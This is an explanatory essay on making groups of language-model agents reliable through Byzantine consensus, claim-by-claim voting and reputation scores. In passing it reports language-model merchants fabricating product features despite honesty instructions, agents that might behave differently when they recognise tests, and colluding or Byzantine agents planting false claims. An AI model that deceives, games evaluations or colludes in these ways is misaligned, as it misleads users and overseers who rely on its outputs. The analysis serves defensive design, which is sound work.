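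Five agents with one possible fault can therefore choose among at most four causes of delay. The number game has 51 possible values, so a group would need 52 agents to guarantee strong validity against one fault. Free text allows so many possible summaries that no group could meet the condition.

Strong validity also guarantees little about quality. The group may decide on a value that only one non-faulty participant proposed, and that value could be the summary with the false claim.

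### Agreeing on several numbers at once

A graded judgment often consists of several numbers, such as scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) shows how settling each number separately can go wrong. Suppose three honest agents divide responsibility for the bridge's delay among three causes, as (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a fourth agent is Byzantine. The agents may then settle on (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each number lies within the range of the honest answers, but together they account for only half of the responsibility.

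Vaidya and Garg therefore require the decision to be a weighted average of the non-faulty participants' vectors, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Any such average of the three honest vectors adds up to 1, as it should. If messages arrive within a known time, exact agreement on vectors of d numbers takes

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

participants. To see why the requirement grows with d, take four agents that have to agree on three numbers, and suppose they start with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). If the first agent is Byzantine, the honest vectors all have 0 in the first place, so the decision must too. The same reasoning applies to the second and third agents, which leaves only (0, 0, 0). But if the fourth agent is Byzantine, the decision has to be an average of the other three vectors, and the numbers in any such average add up to 1. The agents cannot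 tell which of them is Byzantine, so no decision is safe.

Given enough participants, the group first uses a Byzantine protocol to agree on a list of everyone's vectors. Each participant then applies the same rule to the list to find a point that is a weighted average of the remaining vectors no matter which f are removed. Tverberg's theorem in geometry guarantees that such a point exists. One of the possible removals leaves only vectors from non-faulty participants, so the point meets the condition.

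| What the group settles | Participants needed | Possible with five agents and f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One number, approximately | 3f + 1 | Yes |
| One of m unordered values, proposed by a non-faulty participant | More than mf and more than 3f | Up to 4 values |
| d numbers, exactly, with a known limit on delays | max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1) | Up to 3 numbers |
| d numbers, approximately, with no limit on delays | (d + 2)f + 1 | Up to 2 numbers |

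### Why averaging text does not work

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, commonly 768 of them, so a designer might try to combine the five bridge summaries by averaging their embeddings. By Vaidya and Garg's condition, exact agreement on a vector of that length requires 769 × 1 + 1 = 770 agents to tolerate one Byzantine agent, and 1,539 to tolerate two. With 770 agents, their method of finding a safe point would require solving a linear program with about 593,000 variables.

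Five agents are far too few to guarantee a safe point. Unless their vectors happen to line up in a special way, each weighted average of them comes from exactly one set of weights. A safe point would have to give every agent zero weight, since any of them could be the Byzantine one, but the weights must add up to 1, so no safe point exists.

An ordinary average does not provide this protection, and the geometric median that Jo and Park used for scores does not guarantee that the result stays within the range of the honest vectors.

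More agents would not solve the deeper problem that an average of two acceptable answers may not be acceptable. Vaidya and Garg had in mind optimization problems in which any average of workable solutions also works, such as dividing a fixed budget. Plans often lack this property. If one plan steers a car around an obstacle on the left and another steers around it on the right, averaging them steers the car into the obstacle. Numerical answers can lack it too. If the report gives $10 million for extra steel and $30 million for extra labor, and agents disagree about which figure the question means, then $20 million lies between their answers but is wrong under either reading.

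The average of two claims may not be a claim. No sentence is halfway between "the contractor caused the delay" and "the city caused the delay", even though their embeddings have a midpoint. "Both caused it" is a third claim that neither agent made.

The group could instead return whichever of the five texts is closest to the average, so that the result is at least a text that some agent wrote. But a Byzantine agent could copy the nine claims it expects everyone to make and add one false claim, and its text might well be the closest.

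### When wrong answers scatter

A large number of possible answers also has an advantage, because agents that make mistakes may all give different answers. Suppose five compliant agents each have an independent 40% chance of naming the right cause of the bridge's delay. If the wrong answers are always different, two right answers are enough to win a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins. The vote is then right about 66% of the time, more often than a single agent. If agents that err always name the same wrong cause, the right answer needs three votes and wins only about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

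Shared errors on multiple-choice tests suggest that language models often fall between these extremes. Free-text answers can be wrong in more ways, but agents may still tend toward the same error, such as repeating a report's headline figure that the report later corrects.

A Byzantine agent can add its vote to such an error. *Quick Order Fairness* examines how large a lead protects against this in a vote between two options. The paper considers protocols that must choose an option whenever its lead among non-faulty participants exceeds δ. If messages can take arbitrarily long, such protocols are possible only for δ ≥ 2f.

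With five agents, one of them Byzantine, a lead of four votes to none among the honest agents is safe, but a lead of three to one is not. If one of the three is slow and the Byzantine agent votes for the other option, an agent that has collected four votes sees two for each option.

### Agents that are partly right

The classical theory divides participants into faulty and non-faulty, which fits a machine that has crashed or an attacker that lies. Dolev and colleagues loosened the division slightly by allowing different participants to be faulty in different rounds, as long as at most f are faulty at any one time. But an agent that writes a summary with nine true claims and one false claim doesn't fit neatly into either group.

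If one false claim makes an agent faulty, the fault bound soon becomes useless. Suppose each summary makes the same ten claims, and each agent gets each claim right 90% of the time, independently. Only 35% of the summaries are free of errors, and the chance that at most one of the five agents is faulty in this sense is about 5%. For any single claim, however, the chance that at most one agent gets it wrong is about 92%.

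Counting the agent as non-faulty isn't satisfactory either, because the group would then have no reason to reject the false claim. Labeling an agent faulty or non-faulty is more useful for a single claim, where the question is again how many agents get it wrong.

### Voting on one claim at a time

Agents can do this by splitting their texts into separate claims and voting yes or no on each. They propose summaries but decide on a list of accepted claims. Consensus theory allows for this, since *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) defines the values that participants propose and the values they can decide on as two sets, with a validity condition to link them. A procedure for the bridge report could work as follows:

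1. Each agent writes a summary, and a program or model splits it into claims.
2. The wrappers pool the claims, remove obvious duplicates, and agree on a single list.
3. Every agent checks every claim against the report and votes on it.
4. The wrappers agree on a list of all the votes and accept each claim that at least three of the five agents support.

The third step is necessary because the summaries will not all include the same claims. An agent that left out a claim may have thought it false or merely unimportant.

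With a threshold of three votes, the procedure tolerates one Byzantine agent and one mistaken compliant agent on each claim, because a false claim then gets at most two votes and a true one gets at least three. If all five agents are compliant and each judges every claim correctly 90% of the time, independently, the group judges all ten claims correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. Shared errors would reduce this advantage.

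The procedure still needs a rule for matching claims, but mistakes in that rule do less damage. If it misses a duplicate, the agents vote on the same claim twice, but this does not split the vote because every agent votes on each wording. Merging two different claims is worse because one of them disappears from the list. Short claims are also easier to check against a passage of the report or with a program. However, the procedure takes more work. If the five texts contain 30 different claims, the agents have to make 150 judgments.

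Splitting a text also removes context. A summary may correctly say that the contractor missed the deadline, then explain in the next sentence that the city had agreed to an extension. If agents vote on these claims separately, they could accept the first and reject the second, leaving a misleading summary. The splitter can keep such qualifications attached to their claims, but longer claims are harder to judge and more likely to mix truth and error again.

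Claims can also depend on each other logically. Suppose the contractor owes a penalty exactly when it missed the deadline and the contract sets a penalty for that. Five agents vote as follows:

| Agent | Missed the deadline | Contract sets a penalty | Owes a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

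Every agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. As with the shares of responsibility that added up to only a half, each part is acceptable but the whole is not. The agents could vote only on the premises and let a program derive the conclusion. Here, the group would then conclude that the contractor owes a penalty, although four of the five agents think it does not.

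Handling such dependence requires a record of which claims support which, such as the belief record in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*. If a belief turns out to be false, the system removes only that belief and those derived from it, then checks whether any of the removed beliefs still has enough support from other evidence. In the paper's example, an agent wrongly believes a database has crashed and shuts it down. If engineers only restart the database, the agent still believes it has crashed and shuts it down again.

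In a simulation with five agents from three model families, removing the false belief and its consequences reduced repeat errors of this kind from 6.4 to 0.15 per failure. He and Yu present the result only as an illustration, since they recorded a single run and did not keep the exact prompts or model settings. The simulation also tested recovery after the false belief was known, so it did not test whether agents can find the false claim among nine true ones.

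Voting on individual claims cannot show that a summary is complete. Ten accepted claims about the bridge's cost and schedule may all be true even though the summary leaves out a warning about cracks in the bridge's supports. The agents could vote separately on whether anything important is missing, but at least one of them would have to notice the warning first. If all five agents tend to overlook the same kind of problem, none of their texts will mention it.

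## Whether a reputation score predicts what a language-model agent will do next

If one agent has often noticed warnings that the others missed, the group has a reason to give its next objection more weight. This makes sense only if the agent's record predicts its next answer. The case for reputation scores depended on four assumptions: agents behave consistently, somebody can check outcomes, agents keep the same identity, and raters make mistakes independently. Researchers have begun to test scores designed for agent networks, but mostly on simulated nodes, simple programs that the experimenter sets to behave well or badly.

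### One score for different kinds of work

An agent may be good at one kind of work and bad at another. Suppose a software reviewer judged 88 of 90 routine changes correctly, but only 5 of 10 changes to security settings. Its beta score is 94/102 ≈ 0.92 over all 100 changes, but 6/12 = 0.5 for security changes alone.

Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, replaces the single score with a list of 384 numbers, or vector. Its direction represents the subjects an agent is known for, and its length represents how much trust the agent has accumulated. When one agent uses another, it passes on some of its own reputation, much as in EigenTrust, but the amount depends on the subject of the job. In one version, the agent passes on

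f(R, e) = max(0, R · e) e,

where R is its reputation vector and e is a vector of length 1 that represents the subject.

With only two subjects, medicine and finance, an agent might have the reputation (0.9, 0.1). If it hires another agent for a medical job, e is (1, 0) and it passes on 0.9 in medicine, but for a financial job it passes on only 0.1 in finance. A respected medical agent can therefore do little to raise another agent's standing in finance.

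Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 synthetic agents in eight subjects. Ten queries were run, and without an attack, 78% of the top five results for each query, taken together, were agents in the right subject. This fell to 74%, or two fewer results out of 50, when two fake medical agents promoted each other. Three other attacks did not lower the 78% figure. The agents did no actual work, so the test shows that TrustFlow can find a medical agent for a medical question but doesn't measure whether that agent will answer correctly.

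TrustFlow also keeps old evidence at full weight. Seliuchenko proposes to make it fade exponentially but has not built this in. Cairn, a rating service that Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe, already does so. Agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and submit a rating afterward, and each rating loses half its weight every three days. If n is the remaining weight of the evidence and μ is the beta score, Cairn reports

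cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n/(n + 3).

The number c expresses confidence, so an agent with little recent evidence gets a score near 0.5.

| Time since 20 good ratings | Remaining evidence n | Beta score μ | Confidence c | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 3 days | 10 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 9 days | 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

### One name, several models

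Fading old evidence updates the score too slowly when an agent's model changes suddenly. If the agent in the table switched to a model that always fails, its reported score would still be 0.75 after five failures in quick succession.

The agent's operator may not know that the model has been switched. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly runs another. Customers see only the text that comes back, and a dishonest provider can recognize test questions and send those to the advertised model. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), researchers have documented silent downgrades and model switches at services that resell access to several companies' models.

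A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect. Suppose the advertised model is right 92% of the time, the substitute is right 55% of the time, and the provider sends a fifth of all requests to the substitute. The agent's record will settle at about 85%, which is too low for the advertised model and too high for the substitute.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each identity to one version of an agent. The scheme, Binding Agent ID, combines digital fingerprints of the agent's program and configuration with the identity of the person or company responsible for it. The configuration can include the model's weights, prompt and tool permissions. An operator that changes any of these must sign an update, so other agents can tell which version earned which part of the record.

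The agent proves at startup that it is running the registered version. In a prototype for three common agent designs, producing a proof usually took 39 to 48 seconds and checking it took less than a tenth of a second. Proving every step of a model's reasoning still takes too much computation for routine use. An operator that rents its model has no access to the weights, so it needs the provider's cooperation to rule out that the model was swapped.

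### A global score that did worse than chance

Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attack on agents that work in several topics. The simulation had 100 nodes and five topics, and used no language models. Malicious nodes first did good work in code generation and gave each other high ratings. They then moved to security review and did bad work. Accomplices helped transfer their reputation to the new topic, and new fake identities joined them.

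| How callers chose a provider | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.218 |
| One global EigenTrust score | 0.376 |
| A separate EigenTrust score for each topic | 0.216 |
| Linked topic scores with penalties | 0.029 |
| Linked topic scores without penalties | 0.333 |

Random choice ignores agents' records, so attackers get work only in proportion to their numbers. Choosing by the global score gave them more, because their good record in code generation raised the score used to choose security reviewers. Suppose a caller chooses among eight reviewers, two of them malicious, with probability proportional to their scores. If all the scores are equal, it picks a malicious one 25% of the time. If each malicious reviewer has twice the score of each honest one, it picks a malicious one 40% of the time.

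When the attackers stayed within one topic, EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers reduced attack success to 0.039, compared with 0.141 for random choice. Scoring each topic separately kept the attackers' misleading record out of security review, but did no better than chance there, because the attackers had no bad record in that topic that callers could use to avoid them.

The linked system, MG-EigenTrust, lets a node's score in one topic influence its starting trust in similar topics. It also assumes much more about identities. Each node puts up a deposit and has an identity that ties it to a responsible user. When a node does bad work, the simulation can supply a verified proof of fraud. The system then lowers the node's reputation and destroys or freezes its deposit.

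These assumptions account for the improvement. Without penalties, attack success rose to 0.333, worse than random choice, but removing the weights for similarity between topics left it at 0.029. Code generation and security review are closely related, so the weights might help more against attackers that move between unrelated topics. The EigenTrust systems had no fraud proofs or penalties, and separate topic scores might have done much better if they had been combined with these.

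Not every bad job has to produce a proof. In security review, attack success was only 0.087 even when a quarter of the bad jobs produced one. But MG-EigenTrust also flagged 55% of the nodes that were not attackers. Zhang and colleagues say it needs better thresholds and an appeals process before anyone uses it.

The simulation also does not establish where a proof of fraud would come from, and someone would still have to show that a security review was wrong.

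### How a group can penalize the agent that was right

An agent's false claim may go unnoticed, whereas someone who downloads a fake song from a file-sharing network will notice when they play it. A rater that cannot check the claim has to rely on its own judgment. If the raters share an error, they will give bad ratings to an agent that avoids it.

Suppose five agents review software changes. Four run on the same model and overlook a certain kind of permission error, while the fifth runs on a different model and notices it. Each starts with eight good outcomes and two bad ones, for a beta score of 9/12 = 0.75. After every change, each agent gives a good rating to the other agents that voted as it did and a bad rating to the rest.

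When a change contains the permission error, the dissenter votes to reject it and gets four bad ratings, which lower its score to 9/16 ≈ 0.56. Each of the other agents gets three good ratings and one bad one, so its score stays at 12/16 = 0.75. The table compares this with a record that adds one verified outcome per agent for each change.

| Changes with the permission error | Dissenter, rated by peers | Other agents, rated by peers | Dissenter, verified outcomes | Other agents, verified outcomes |
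|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

No agent in this example lies, but after three such changes the dissenter's score is below 0.5. A group that weights votes by each voter's odds of being right would then treat the dissenter's vote to reject as evidence for merging.

More ratings do not fix this. Suppose the permission error affects one change in ten, and all five agents judge the remaining changes correctly. The dissenter is always right, but its score approaches 0.90. The other four agents are right 90% of the time, and their scores approach 0.975.

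*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol with a similar rule for agents that vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. An agent's reputation rises when its vote matches the final decision and falls when it does not. Johnson argues that honest agents will end up with higher scores than malicious ones, but acknowledges that the argument is circular because it assumes honest agents already hold most of the voting weight.

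Under the protocol, an agent can dispute an accepted entry before a new panel. If it wins, it gains reputation and the agents that approved the entry lose some. But only agents with a high reputation may file disputes, so a dissenter that is outvoted too often could lose this right. A new panel that runs on the same model as the old one would probably make the same mistake.

### Penalties without knowing the truth

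Complaints from people harmed by an agent's actions are another source of evidence. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty based on complaints in an online marketplace. Four language models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, acted as merchants and wrote product listings, where they could invent features to attract buyers. The complaints were simulated. When the merchants faced competition, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even when they were instructed to be honest.

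The marketplace cannot check the features. It sees only the share of buyers who complain, D, which includes some satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. In each round, it lowers a merchant's reputation r, a number from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ protects honest merchants. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, τ might be 7.5%, and a merchant with a complaint rate of 5% loses nothing. The factor 1 + λr makes the same excess of complaints cost more for merchants with a high reputation, since buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully and so complain less. With the value that Yang and colleagues chose, λ ≈ 3.6, the penalty is 4.6 times as severe at the highest reputation as at the lowest.

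Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a beta score and 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints. The rule also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers on all four models.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. It protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales. The models became more honest only when their software responded to a drop in reputation by adding an instruction to the prompt to reconsider whatever might have reduced their sales. When the software kept that instruction in the prompt, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. This fits the economic argument for reputation, which assumes that operators respond to lost sales.

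The same models continued to fabricate when doing so did not affect their reputation. A clean record from a marketplace with penalties may therefore not predict how an agent behaves where lying is not penalized.

Complaints also work only if enough victims notice the harm. Let p be the share of misled buyers who complain and s the share of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. If τ is 50% above s, a careful liar can avoid the penalty as long as the false share of its added features is no more than

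0.5s/(p − s).

With s = 5% and p = 30%, this is 10%. If p is 7.5% or lower, everything the merchant adds can be false. A reviewer whose mistakes stay hidden for months would be in a similar position, because almost nobody would complain in time.

The threshold is meant for random mistakes, and mistakes that many agents share can exceed it. If most buyers use agents with the same misconception, they may all complain about an honest merchant whose listing contradicts it. Yang and colleagues did not test this case or collusion among merchants.

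### Cheap identities and similar raters

Penalties matter little to an agent that can easily return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyzes an operator that builds a good reputation, uses it for one large fraud and starts again.

A good reputation is also cheap to buy in some existing systems. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, and *AgentValve* (2026) reports that its registries have been live on Ethereum since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied the registries on three networks and found that a single feedback record, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to fabricate a reputation. The registries report a plain average, and one reviewer had submitted 1,181 records about the same agent.

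Under Cairn's formula, one perfect rating raises a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.54, but a hundred raise it to 0.98 and would cost 27 cents at the lowest price in the study. The formula therefore needs a limit on who can submit ratings, such as requiring proof that the rater used the agent. According to *AgentValve*, feedback in the ERC-8004 registries rarely includes such proof.

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scores on simulated agents, some of which lied, colluded, slandered others, or behaved well at first and then turned bad. The scores were accurate as long as most raters were honest. On average, they were within 0.017 of unreliable agents' true success rates, and the system detected 95% of the agents that turned bad. Once slanderers made up about half of the raters, the system flagged almost every honest agent. It also stopped detecting groups of colluding agents once they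 were no longer a minority.

The simulated honest raters always knew whether an answer was correct. Real raters that share an error would have the same effect on a correct dissenter as slanderers. In the permission error example, four of the five agents shared the error.

How agents use the scores also affects what the system learns. When callers chose at random, Cairn identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed liars and false accusations. When callers favored agents with higher scores, F1 was still 0.94. But when they used only agents with good scores and sufficient evidence, it dropped to 0.07, because callers never tried the liars and so collected no evidence against them.

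Chard and colleagues also tried real language models as raters. Gemma-4-31B rated about three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (0.03), so they measured something other than popularity. Claude Sonnet also rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings correlated with Gemma's at 0.85.

This agreement may mean that both models recognized good comments, or that they shared the same preferences. The study had no independent measure of quality to separate the two explanations. It also compared the ratings with popularity, not with the quality of the same agents' later comments, so it does not show that a good rating predicts good conduct.

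Johnson tested Deliberative Curation on 100 simulated agents, again without language models. Some voted honestly, while others approved everything, copied the agent with the highest reputation, or built up trust to exploit it. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good.

| Method | 40% honest, 10% malicious | 25% honest, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
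| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation helped more when there were more bad agents, but hiding each vote until every agent had voted helped most. Hiding votes prevents agents from copying each other, but Johnson acknowledges that the protocol would still miss errors caused by a blind spot the agents share.

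Johnson tested the protocol on human raters by replaying 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, a program in which users of the social network X rate notes on posts. For notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the program's decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a majority vote. For notes with more than 200 ratings, it matched 95.0% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a majority vote. Weighting by reputation may therefore be most useful when there are few raters, though a match does not prove that the program's decision was right.

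*MiniRep* (2026), a system for groups of agents that debate a question, tries to reduce the effect of similar raters by limiting the influence of agents that share an underlying model. This requires knowing which model each agent runs on, and it does not remove errors that different models have in common.

### What an informative record requires

An agent's record is most informative when it consists of verified outcomes from one narrow type of task, for one fixed version of the model, under an identity that is hard to replace. A company can arrange much of this for the agents that review its code. It can issue their identities, pin the model version, and keep separate records for security changes and routine ones. It can get verified outcomes by mixing changes with known flaws into ordinary work, although the results would mislead if the agents recognized the tests and behaved differently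 on them.

On an open network, a deposit can make an identity costly to abandon. Zhang and colleagues require the seizable part of the deposit to be at least as large as the most an agent could gain from one attack. If an attack could earn $10,000 and the system can seize half of the deposit, the deposit must be $20,000. If only a quarter of attacks can be proved, the deposit must be $80,000 for the expected loss to match the gain. Honest agents have to put up the same money, which may keep small operators out.

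Narrow records also contain less evidence. Suppose an agent has 200 verified outcomes, 180 of them good. Under the beta model, there is a 90% chance that its true success rate lies between about 86% and 93%. If the outcomes are split evenly among five types of task and four model versions, the record for the current version on one type of task has only ten. With nine good outcomes out of ten, the 90% range widens to between about 64% and 97%. That is enough to distinguish the agent from one that guesses, but not an excellent reviewer from a mediocre one.
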